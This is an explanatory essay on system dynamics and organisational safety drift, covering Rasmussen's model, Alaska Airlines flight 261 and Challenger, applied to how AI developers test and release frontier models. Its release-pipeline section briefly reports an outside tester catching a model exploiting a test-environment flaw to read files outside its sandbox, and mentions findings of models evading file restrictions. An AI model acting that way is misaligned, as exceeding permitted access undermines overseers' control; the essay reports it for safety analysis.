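# System dynamics models of safety erosion under rapid AI release

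## Feedback loops, delays and how an AI model is released

System dynamics is a method of simulating how a system changes over time. A modeller specifies the quantities that accumulate in the system, the rates at which they rise and fall, the feedback loops and the delays, and a computer calculates how the system behaves. Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, developed the method in the 1950s for industrial management. Safety researchers later used it to study how organizations that run hazardous technology lose their safety margin, the distance between how they work and the point beyond which an accident becomes likely. The same question now arises for AI companies, because they release powerful models in quick succession and have limited time for safety testing before each planned release.

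The safety researchers were puzzled that the safety margin shrinks even where staff are competent and the safety rules are written down. The MIT engineers Marais and Leveson give NASA and Bhopal as examples in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*. After a fire on the Apollo launch pad in 1967, NASA set up one of the best safety programmes of its time. Nearly two decades later, the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger wrote of a "silent safety program". NASA reorganized and made safety more senior at headquarters, yet the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, revealed many of the same weaknesses. The Indian government blamed the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, which killed at least 2,000 people, on badly performed maintenance. Marais and Leveson object that the plant had been moving for years towards a state in which almost any departure from routine could set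 off an accident. Both cases come from the record of disasters, so they show that safety margins do shrink slowly, but not how often this happens.

System dynamics explains people's behaviour by the structure they work in. Sterman (2001), in *System Dynamics Modeling*, notes that different people in the same structure tend to behave alike, while observers attribute the behaviour to character. If that is right, replacing a careless manager will not help much, and one has to examine what accumulates in the system and which feedback loops are at work.

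### A backlog of test findings

Take a team that tests an AI model before release. Testers report findings: the model gives dangerous instructions when a request is worded in a certain way, say, or it gets round a restriction on which files it may open. Engineers then fix each finding or explain why it is harmless. The unresolved findings form a stock, a quantity that accumulates. Reports flow in and resolutions flow out. Each week,

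new backlog = old backlog + findings reported − findings resolved.

Suppose a team has a backlog of 20 unresolved findings, which it considers acceptable, and that 12 new findings arrive and 10 get resolved each week (these numbers are invented). After ten weeks the backlog has doubled to 20 + 10 × (12 − 10) = 40. A manager who tracks only how many findings the team resolves would see nothing wrong, because that number has stayed at 10 a week. Raising it to 12 would only hold the backlog at 40.

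People get this easy arithmetic wrong. Sterman reports a test in which graduate students at an elite business school saw graphs of the water running into and out of a bathtub and had to draw the level in the tub. Their average score was 46%.

The inflow also depends on what people choose to report. Marais and Leveson cite the example of the US aviation regulator, which for a time gave pilots immunity from prosecution if they reported near-collisions. Reports tripled, then fell by a factor of six once the regulator withdrew the immunity. A backlog of findings can therefore shrink because the model is safer or because testers are reporting less of what they find.

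A reinforcing loop is a circle of causes that amplifies a change. When the backlog is long, engineers spend time sorting it, merging duplicates and rereading old reports. That leaves fewer hours for resolving findings, so the backlog grows faster. In this example, the team resolves one fewer finding a week for every 20 findings in the backlog above the original 20.

| Week | Backlog, team always resolves 10 | Backlog, with the reinforcing loop | Resolved per week, with the loop |
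|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 40 | 45 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 86 | 6.7 |
| 30 | 80 | 153 | 3.4 |

By week ten the loop has added five findings, which nobody would notice. By week thirty it has nearly doubled the backlog. Marais and Leveson warn that exponential growth starts slowly, and that by the time it is obvious, it may be too late to control it.

A balancing loop counteracts a change. It compares the level of a stock with a goal and acts in proportion to the gap:

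rate = (goal − level) / delay.

The delay here is the time over which the team tries to close the gap. With a goal of 20, a level of 40 and a delay of five weeks, the backlog should change by (20 − 40) / 5 = −4 a week. Since 12 findings still arrive each week, the engineers have to resolve 16 in the first week. The next week the backlog is 36 and the required change is −3.2 a week. The gap shrinks by a fifth each week, so progress slows as the backlog nears the goal. After ten weeks the backlog is about 22.

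That calculation assumes the manager knows today's backlog. Suppose the manager's figures are four weeks old. The backlog falls to 20 in week five, but the latest report still shows 36, so the extra engineers stay on and the backlog keeps falling, to 12 by week nine. The manager then moves people to other work, again relying on old figures, and the backlog climbs back past the goal to about 23 in week 21 before it settles. Marais and Leveson compare this to a helmsman who mistakes a slow response for no response, turns the rudder further and heads for the opposite bank. Knowing about a delay does little to prevent this mistake. Sterman cites research in which people ignored delays that the experimenters had described to them.

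### Eroding goals

So far the goal has stayed at 20. But a team that has lived with 35 unresolved findings for two months, without any harm that it knows of, may start to regard 30 as a reasonable target. The goal then has an equation of its own, the mirror image of the first:

rate of change of goal = (level − goal) / delay of the goal.

If the goal and the backlog each adjust toward the other with a delay of five weeks, the backlog is 36 and the goal 24 after one week. After two weeks they are 33.6 and 26.4, and within about two months both are very close to 30. Half of the gap closed because engineers resolved findings, and half because the team came to expect less. A chart of the gap alone doesn't show this split. If the goal had adjusted more slowly, with a delay of 20 weeks, both would have ended at 24.

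System dynamicists call this pattern eroding goals. It can repeat, with another burst of 20 findings starting from 30 and ending at 40. The bare equation is symmetrical, though, so a quiet spell would tighten the goal as readily as a busy one loosens it, and over the years the two might cancel out. For erosion to last, something has to make loosening easier than tightening. Marais and Leveson point to pressure for performance from outside the safety programme, and to habit, since each lowering of the goal makes the next one more acceptable. Safety programmes cost money immediately but their benefits come later, so they look ineffective just when someone is asking for savings.

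Rogelio Oliva's study of a large commercial bank, which Sterman summarizes, describes a more concrete mechanism. Staffing matched demand on average, but in busy periods employees spent less time with each customer, and these shortcuts gradually became the norm. Management mistook the shorter meetings for higher productivity and cut staff, which made the next busy period worse. The effect is asymmetric because a quiet week does not restore the lost posts. The study concerns service quality rather than accidents, but safety testing also has an output that is easy to measure, a quality that is hard to see, and a fluctuating workload.

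Goals can also erode without any change in their wording. Marais and Leveson describe an "eternally receding deadline", where the target stays the same but the date for meeting it keeps moving back. They propose tying the goal to a standard that someone outside the organization sets and enforces, as regulators do for nuclear power. In the equation, this makes the goal's delay so long that the goal hardly moves. An outside standard at least makes a change in the goal visible.

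### Diagrams, illustrations and calibrated models

Work in this field comes in three grades, which support different claims. The simplest is a causal diagram, which uses arrows to show which quantities raise or lower others. Marais and Leveson's archetypes are causal diagrams, offered as a preliminary set for investigators to start from. In one, technical advances improve performance, which funds further advances, while understanding of the new technology falls further behind and safety declines. The diagram also includes investment in understanding, which counteracts the decline. Which effect is stronger depends on the strength and speed of each link, and the diagram has no numbers for these. According to Sterman, once several loops interact, people generally cannot predict what the system will do by intuition.

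An illustrative simulation, such as the backlog example, adds equations and plausible numbers. It proves that a mechanism can produce a pattern, for instance that old figures alone can make a backlog rise and fall repeatedly. Readers can also change one number and see which results change. The simulation cannot establish that any real team has a delay of five weeks.

A calibrated simulation takes its numbers from records of the stocks and flows over time. Sterman works through the whole sequence, from diagram to simulation, for the spread of a new computer. The diagram has a reinforcing loop, in which buyers tell others, and a balancing loop, in which the market runs out of people who have not yet bought. The equations give sales as the number of contacts between buyers and non-buyers multiplied by the chance that a contact leads to a purchase. He then compares the simulated curve with actual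 sales. A good fit is some evidence for the model, although another set of loops might fit equally well. Even here, Sterman insists that "simulations are not tools to predict the future", and recommends using them to try out decisions before making them.

### How a frontier model reaches the public in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and GPT respectively, publish enough information to trace a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from training to release. The stages overlap, and developers can save time at each one.

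Testing begins during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several snapshots, copies of the model saved along the way, with a final judgement on the version meant for release. The company's own staff ran most of these tests. Some tests are slow, especially uplift trials, in which people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help so that researchers can measure how much difference it makes. Anthropic may skip these for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It can also reduce testing by comparing a model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low risk of acting against its developers' intentions. Such shortcuts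 are reasonable if the earlier assessment was right, but any error in it carries over to every model whose assessment relies on it.

Employees use a model before the public does. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before opening the model to wide internal use, the first time it had held such a review. The company also admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. Such late findings add to the backlog when the least time remains to resolve them.

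Outside testers examine the model next, or at the same time. Anthropic considers their results in its launch decision. One outside tester caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. Developers can save time by giving testers late or limited access, and the length of this testing window is one of the few quantities in the process that outsiders can sometimes measure. A newer arrangement places testers inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four participating organizations, including Apollo Research. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use, with the right to disclose the limits of its access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised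 "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The developer assesses the test results under its safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, then advises the leadership on whether to deploy, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The decision on whether a model has reached a threshold can greatly delay or speed up its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that stronger safeguards became a requirement when the company concluded in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

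Safety goals could also erode through the developers' frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine state conditions for halting deployment. All twelve allow for revisions, which may reflect better understanding or a lower standard. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. In both cases the developer chooses the thresholds, which makes them a weaker anchor than the one Marais and Leveson recommend, though publication makes changes easier to spot.

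When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, abilities and safeguards. Anthropic's system cards don't contain a full risk analysis. A periodic risk report covers all its models, and each card discusses only what the new model changes. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to rewrite the whole argument for each release, but the argument becomes outdated between reports.

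Release often happens in stages. Mythos Preview went only to a small number of partners. Since then Anthropic has released single models in two forms, Fable for everyone and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. The latest example is described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that the company had set Fable's safeguards conservatively in order to release it "both safely and quickly". The safeguards would sometimes block harmless requests, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions. The faster release made Fable less convenient to use, but it shows that releasing a model sooner need not reduce the safety margin.

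Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public use, followed by incident response. Developers may be tempted to save time by postponing a test until after launch and relying on monitoring to catch the problems the test would have found. Staff then learn of those problems when they may already be testing the next model.

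Developers sometimes add time as well. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in part of the training of its newest models while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. This is a balancing loop, because the company saw a gap between its models and its safeguards and slowed training so the safeguards could catch up.

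## Rasmussen's model of drift towards the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, argued that ordinary work makes safety standards easier to loosen than to tighten. He first studied safety systems for industrial plants, and accident records led him to study operators, then their managers, then regulators. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, cites court reports on Bhopal, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. He interpreted these disasters as the result of organizations migrating towards an accident under competitive pressure to cut costs, rather than of independent failures that happened to coincide. Competition is an odd explanation for Chernobyl, a Soviet state plant, so the model should not depend on markets.

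### Boundaries and gradients

Rules leave workers a lot of freedom. A written instruction usually covers one task, while the person following it has several tasks to do and faces conditions that its author did not foresee. Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power stations, and that civil servants can stage a strike by following every rule. He therefore pictures a space of possible working practices, in which people search for a way to get the job done.

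Three boundaries enclose the space. An organization cannot cover its costs if it crosses the boundary of economic failure, and its staff cannot keep up if it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload. The physician Richard Cook (2015) illustrates the first with an empty, unlit building and the second with collapsed workers. The third is the safety boundary, which Rasmussen calls the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. Past it, people may lose control of the hazardous process.

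Within the space there are two gradients, or slopes. Managers create a cost gradient by rewarding cheaper and faster work, and workers discover an effort gradient as they find easier ways to do a task. Both slopes lead away from the economic and workload boundaries, and so towards the safety boundary. Rasmussen drew this as a diagram and gave no equation, but the diagram amounts to:

movement towards the safety boundary = cost pressure + effort pressure − safety pressure + random variation.

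The random variation comes from people trying things out as local conditions change. Rasmussen compares it to Brownian motion, the jittering of molecules in a gas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that practice jumps 10 units in a random direction each week, while the pressures together move it 1 unit a week towards the boundary. The jumps partly cancel, so their typical net effect grows only with the square root of time. After four weeks, the pressures have moved practice 4 units and the jumps about 20. After 100 weeks, each has moved it about 100 units. After 400 weeks, the pressures have moved it 400 units and the jumps about 200. A manager looking back over a month would see only noise, and would need several years of records to see the direction.

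Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen warns that they work only while someone keeps them up, because the pressures they oppose never stop.

### Why nobody sees the steps add up

Rasmussen's analysis traces the Zeebrugge ferry accident to decisions made in many parts of the shipping business. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Separately, managers had moved the ferry to the Zeebrugge route and were applying time pressure, and the crew had changed its docking procedure. How far one person can safely go depends on how much of the safety margin others have already used, but the people who made these decisions worked in different departments and could not see how their decisions combined.

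Extra defences can make this drift worse. Hazardous plants usually have several independent protections, so that one failure does no harm. This "defence in depth" also means that a worker who bypasses one protection sees no effect. If three barriers each fail once in 100 times when needed, all three fail together once in a million times. If staff neglect two of them until each fails half the time, the combined chance rises to 1 in 400. That is 2,500 times worse, yet the plant still has a 78% chance of getting through the next 100 emergencies without an accident. Rasmussen concludes that where pressure to save money dominates, such defences are likely to decay systematically.

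Rasmussen also thinks that widening the margin does not help for long, because people adapt to it. He mentions that users of radar and anti-lock brakes changed their behaviour in response to these improvements. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people practise near it. He suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that shrinks unpredictably under pressure.

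### Going solid

Cook and Rasmussen (2005) extended the model in *Going solid*, which represents an organization's practice as a single operating point. Because nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies, the organization also adopts its own limit, which they call the marginal boundary. Cook's *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety* (2015) identifies this limit with rules, policies and regulations. Staff who notice that they have crossed it try to get back. But crossing it saves effort or money and usually does no harm, so organizations are tempted to test it, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". After enough harmless crossings, the limit moves outward. A painful, well-publicized accident moves it back in one step.

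The accepted limit thus erodes much as the goal for the backlog of test findings did. Sociologists call this same shift in what people accept "normalization of deviance".

The other idea concerns slack. In nuclear power slang, a steam boiler "goes solid" when liquid water fills it completely. With no steam left to absorb changes in pressure, the boiler suddenly becomes hard to control. Cook and Rasmussen saw the same thing happen in hospitals. In one, surgeons had nearly finished a routine operation on patient A, but the recovery room was full. One of its places held patient B, who needed an intensive care bed. Patient C had that bed but was well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was occupied by patient D, who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to fetch him. The end of patient A's operation therefore depended on when that relative arrived. The hospital stayed in this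 state for about five weeks.

Normally a full hospital unit can hold patients back or send them elsewhere, so its problems don't spread to other units. Engineers call such a system loosely coupled. Once every unit is full, the system is tightly coupled, and a small delay in one unit spreads to the others. Staff then protect themselves in ways that prolong the bed shortage. A doctor may keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for a surgical patient due later, and ward staff may report that they are still cleaning a bed that is ready. Managers have a reason to tolerate this, because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

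In the model, going solid makes the operating point swing more widely rather than move steadily towards the boundary. Risk therefore depends on the size of the swings as well as on the point's average distance from the boundary, and an organization that works near its limit can stay fairly safe if it keeps the swings small. Cook and Rasmussen support the argument with cases but offer no measurements. They say there are few research results in this area and ask for ways to track the operating point over time.

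### Simulating the model

J. B. Morrison and R. L. Wears turned the diagram into a system dynamics simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, presented at a conference in 2017 and published in 2021. They report that, in a variety of scenarios, the simulation reproduces the behaviour Rasmussen and others described, in which the limit of acceptable performance drifts and the organization can end up operating near the margin, at very high risk of catastrophic failure. Their experiments also suggest some ways to improve safety.

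*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) extends the simulation to shipping and includes some of the structure. Morrison and Wears placed everything on one vertical scale, from less safe to safer, and merged the workload and economic boundaries into one. Both remaining limits can move, each through a reinforcing loop. When practice falls below the accepted safety limit without an accident, the limit drops too, safety pressure weakens, and practice falls further. Managers who have seen the organization work more cheaply come to expect it, so efficiency pressure grows.

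A few lines of arithmetic show what the first loop can do, again with invented numbers and much less detail than a real simulation. Put the safety boundary at 0 and the accepted limit at 50. Cost pressure keeps normal practice at the accepted limit, and once a month someone goes 5 points beyond it. If nothing bad happens, the limit moves by a fifth of that excursion:

new limit = old limit − 0.2 × size of the harmless excursion.

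If the limit were fixed, practice would never fall below 45. With the moving limit, an excursion reaches the safety boundary in month 46. Until then, every month looks the same to the people involved, with one excursion of 5 points and no harm. They would have to compare the limit with the original 50 to notice the change.

If the organization goes solid in month 36, excursions triple to 15 points. The accepted limit has fallen to 15 by then, so the first large excursion causes an accident, ten months earlier than otherwise. In month 1, an excursion of the same size would have taken practice only to 35. Cook and Rasmussen most feared this combination of a sudden loss of slack and a margin already used up over a long quiet period.

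Nizar and colleagues treated workload as a separate pressure and divided the organization into a ship's crew and its managers on shore. In one scenario the managers notice only some of the crew's shortcuts, and in the other they know about all of them. Across 100 runs of each scenario, accidents over ten simulated years averaged 8.6 under the poorly informed managers and 5.0 under the well-informed ones, a reduction of 42%. Over a single year the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, and the variation between runs was far larger than the difference, so one year's accident record would be weak evidence of which kind of manager was in charge.

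The 42% does not apply to real ships, because the researchers chose the numbers on theoretical grounds and the scale has no physical unit. For the doctoral thesis *Situation Awareness in Engine Resources Management*, Nizar (2023) showed a later version of the diagram to a safety manager at a shipping company and revised it after the manager's comments. This feedback makes the arrows more plausible but doesn't supply the missing data. Like the backlog example, these simulations show only that the loops can produce drift.

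### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an MD-83 airliner crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. An MD-83's horizontal tail tilts when a motor turns a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut. On this aircraft, the nut's threads had worn away for lack of grease. Sidney Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the time between greasings had grown since the aircraft's predecessor entered service.

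| Year | Arrangement | Flight hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Manufacturer's recommendation | 300–350 |
| 1985 | Every second "B check", one check per 350 hours | 700 |
| 1987 | Every second B check, one check per 500 hours | 1,000 |
| 1988 | No more B checks; every eighth "A check", one per 125 hours | 1,000 |
| 1991 | Every eighth A check, one per 150 hours | 1,200 |
| 1994 | Every eighth A check, one per 200 hours | 1,600 |
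| 1996 | A separate task every eight months | about 2,550 |

The interval between greasings of the jackscrew grew at least sevenfold, but no step after 1985 added more than about 60%. In 1987, 1991 and 1994 the number of general checks between greasings stayed the same while the checks moved further apart. Someone who approved a longer gap between checks therefore also approved less frequent greasing, perhaps without thinking about it. An obvious reason to seek longer intervals was that the original recommendation could ground an aircraft every few weeks.

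A second protection weakened at the same time. Mechanics can measure the play between screw and nut, which shows directly how far the threads have worn. The manufacturer recommended this "end-play check" every 3,600 hours. Alaska did it every 5,000 hours from 1985, about every 6,400 from 1988 and about every 9,550 from 1996. At the last check of the accident aircraft, in 1997, the play was 0.040 inches, exactly the maximum allowed. Mechanics measured less play in further checks, and the airline returned the aircraft to service with the old parts. Eight months of flying was about 2,550 hours, so at the recommended interval the aircraft would have had at least two more checks before the crash.

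How far Alaska's staff were doing normal, reasonable work is disputed. Dekker writes of the extensions, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, judged that Alaska had not greased the jackscrew enough, and that both longer intervals and their approval by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had contributed to the crash. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that the board found that the FAA had allowed the extensions "without good reason" and that its surveillance of the airline had been deficient for years. The trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases adds that inspectors had cited Alaska several times for inadequate maintenance programmes.

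Dekker's account also includes a maintenance failure that was distinct from the drift. The recovered jackscrew showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled date, and may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Missing a scheduled greasing, or doing it badly, was a failure even by the relaxed standard of 1996, but the longer interval made such a failure more dangerous. One missed greasing leaves the threads without fresh grease for 1,400 hours when the interval is 700 hours, and for 5,100 hours when it is 2,550. The drift had used up the tolerance for an ordinary mistake, much as Rasmussen expected of layered defences.

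According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, dry residue had plugged the passage through which grease reaches the threads, which the NTSB's findings do not specifically mention. If the passage was blocked for long, greasing more often might have done little except give mechanics more chances to notice the problem. The longer interval between end-play checks would then matter more, because those checks measure wear whatever its cause. In its *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*, Boeing also blames the combination of poor lubrication and late inspection, but it had taken over the aircraft's manufacturer and so had an interest in pointing to maintenance.

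### Migration, practical drift and drift into failure

Writers on safety often use "drift" for three ideas, and Alaska Airlines flight 261 has an example of each. Rasmussen's migration is movement under pressure, as when maintenance intervals lengthen because aircraft earn nothing on the ground. Scott Snook's practical drift (2000) is the separation of local practice from central design. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* describes it as uncoupling, in which local units adapt rules to their own circumstances. The nearest match at Alaska is the tool for the end-play check. The airline had only one, which it had built itself, and the tool did not come close to meeting the manufacturer's specifications.

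In Dekker's account of drift into failure, the organizations meant to protect safety take part in the drift. In his aviation example, the manufacturer, the airlines, the regulator and various committees kept rewriting the maintenance standard as they gained experience, so the standard changed along with the practice. Dekker attributes this to an imbalance in feedback. An airline can immediately measure what a longer maintenance interval saves, but it can't measure how much safety it has given up, and every uneventful flight seems to confirm the decision.

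An auditor looking for drift by comparing practice with the current rules could have found the home-made tool, but would have passed the 2,550-hour interval because it was the rule. Dekker makes a similar point about incident reports. Skipping a 2,500-hour end-play check might have counted as an incident before 1985, but by 1996 the longer gap between checks was official and there was nothing to report.

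### If nobody can see the boundary

Cook and Rasmussen concede that only accidents show unambiguously where the safety boundary lies. Critics can fairly question the usefulness of a model whose central quantity becomes known only after a disaster.

One reply is that the pressures and the movement are visible even when the boundary is not. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 5 rev2* (2022) argues that organizations can learn from these forces in everyday operations, because the forces are always present. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports Leveson's view that migration towards higher risk is predictable and that organizations can detect it with leading indicators. Some software engineers have begun trying to measure such movement in the records of running systems. In the example with the accepted limit, a manager who saw the limit fall from 50 to 30 would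 have good reason to ask questions, even without knowing that the accident lay at 0.

This reply only partly answers the critic. If the boundary is unknown, movement gives a direction but no probability of an accident, and a manager could always answer that the original margin was excessive, which is sometimes true. Rasmussen has a better answer for well-understood technology, where engineers can calculate the conditions for safe operation in advance and then check whether they still hold. The jackscrew came close to this case because it had a published wear limit and a way to measure wear. Rasmussen admits that for looser kinds of work, finding the boundary was still a research problem.

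### Drift and hindsight

The other objection, that drift is identified in hindsight, is harder to answer. Investigators who know that an accident happened can pick out the steps that led to it, and almost any accident then looks like drift. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on drift in healthcare, calls it a seemingly universal truth that early warning signals are found after major accidents. Rasmussen explains that investigators will always find a broken rule because people adapt rules all the time. The same reasoning applies to his theory, since investigators will always find adaptations too. Dekker goes further and writes that all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes. If so, drift cannot explain why one airline had an accident and another did not.

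The reply is to look at organizations that have had no accident. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000), published three weeks after the crash, began this comparison. Airborne Express serviced the jackscrew every 500 flight hours, American Airlines every 900 and Hawaiian every 1,000. Alaska's interval was among the longest, which supports the drift account. But US Airways also waited 2,500 hours, and the FAA had approved all of these schedules, so the interval alone did not determine which airline crashed. The survey also covered only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the other airlines had changed their schedules or had always used them.

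A proper test would follow many operators of the same aircraft for years and measure changes from a fixed reference point, such as the manufacturer's first recommendation. Several results would count against Rasmussen's model. Intervals might shorten about as often as they lengthen. Airlines with plenty of money and spare aircraft might lengthen them as much as airlines under pressure, in which case the pressure is not the cause. Jackscrews might wear no faster at 2,500-hour intervals than at 500-hour intervals, which would mean that the longer intervals had not brought airlines closer to the safety boundary. Or airlines might lengthen intervals only after measured wear had stayed low, and shorten them again when it rose, which would be better described as learning than as drift. Nobody can check this last possibility for Alaska, because the airline's technicians never had to keep their end-play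 readings.

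## Normalization of deviance

Alaska Airlines' longest greasing interval was an approved rule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar situation at NASA when she studied the decisions behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In the process she called "normalization of deviance", people in an organization notice a departure from a norm, officially accept it, and see no harm follow. This sets a precedent for accepting the next departure, which may be larger. Insiders come to regard as normal a practice that outsiders would still call deviant.

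In Vaughan's original case of normalization of deviance, the deviation was in the hardware. Rocket seals suffered damage that their designers had not expected. Later writers more often apply the term to staff who skip steps in a procedure. Either can happen without the other. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts, for example, that NASA's engineers followed their procedures closely.

### Damage to the O-rings

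The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the secondary as a backup for the primary. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them. In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how they gave up that expectation.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
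|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, pressure opened a joint by up to 0.052 inches, when engineers had expected it to close | Kept the basic design, with larger rings and thicker shims |
| November 1981 | Hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second flight | Left the damage out of the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the requirement for one |
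| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, found that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, and accepted further erosion |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), soot got past primary rings | Continued flying |
| April 1985 | Gas eroded a secondary ring, which meant that the primary ring had failed | Imposed a "launch constraint" in July and waived it six times in a row |

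By January 1986 engineers had found heat damage to the seals on 14 of 24 flights, including nine of the last ten. A safety check probably contributed to the damage. Technicians tested the seals by forcing air into the joint, and by early 1984 NASA had raised the test pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. Engineers at both organizations suspected that the higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas reach the seals. Yet the managers of the booster project counted the 200-pound test as one reason to think the joint was safe.

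Vaughan found that the same five steps recurred: engineers saw a sign of danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers analysed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. In 1984 the worst erosion engineers predicted was only 0.005 inches less than an O-ring had survived in the laboratory, but this margin came from a calculation and a test, and each safe flight seemed to confirm it. Engineers had once expected no damage, but now they compared new damage with an amount they had already accepted.

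According to Vaughan in *System Effects*, warnings were hard to interpret at the time, so they did not break the sequence. A flight with damage might be followed by one without, so the latest fix appeared to have worked. Some damage arose in conditions that seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, engineers expected to find it.

Senior managers had even less information. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts, but by the top level the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem without anyone intending it. The Presidential Commission found that the two most senior levels of shuttle management did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers, although they had heard about O-ring damage in earlier years.

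### How the burden of proof moved

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, did not accept their reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. People on the call asked Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he lacked the data. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour and came back in favour of launching.

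Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, testified that on that night, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Missing data normally stops a launch, but it lets the launch go ahead if the burden of proof lies with those who want to wait. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the proof was also impossible to give. Five of the boosters' six joints between segments held the next morning, so a proof that the cold would make them fail would have been wrong about most of them.

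Lund said he needed several days to realize that the roles had switched, perhaps partly because much of the switch had already happened. In 1981, someone who wanted to fly with burned seals would have had to explain why that was safe, but after the 1984 analysis, someone who wanted to stop had to explain why the next flight would be worse than the ones NASA had already accepted.

The testimony probably makes Thiokol's engineers look more united than they were. Boisjoly recalled that nobody had spoken in favor of launching. But Vaughan notes that 15 working engineers took part in the call, and that the Commission heard only the seven who opposed the launch.

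### Rule-breaking, calculated risk and learning

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. The Commission had listed apparent rule violations, and she chose the three most controversial to study closely. All three turned out to comply with NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review, whereas people who deliberately break a rule usually hide it.

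Normalization of deviance differs from taking a calculated risk, which means accepting a danger one believes is real for the sake of a benefit. Feynman thought NASA had done this, and compared it to Russian roulette. Vaughan replies that the engineers believed their analysis had shown the flights to be safe. Feynman was astonished to read "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but NASA's procedure required the phrase, so it was on the charts for other shuttle parts too. Vaughan also points out that NASA often delayed launches. It had postponed Challenger's last flight three times and the flight before it seven times.

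This account does not fit everyone. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly called flying "without fear of failure" a "mistakenly accepted position" in a memo to Lund, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. Vaughan argues that his warning of a catastrophe sounded routine at NASA because the word was an official category for more than 700 shuttle parts. That may explain why his readers stayed calm, but it doesn't show that Boisjoly meant the word as a formality. An organization can evidently normalize a danger while some of its members still see it. Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's explanation for a related reason, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

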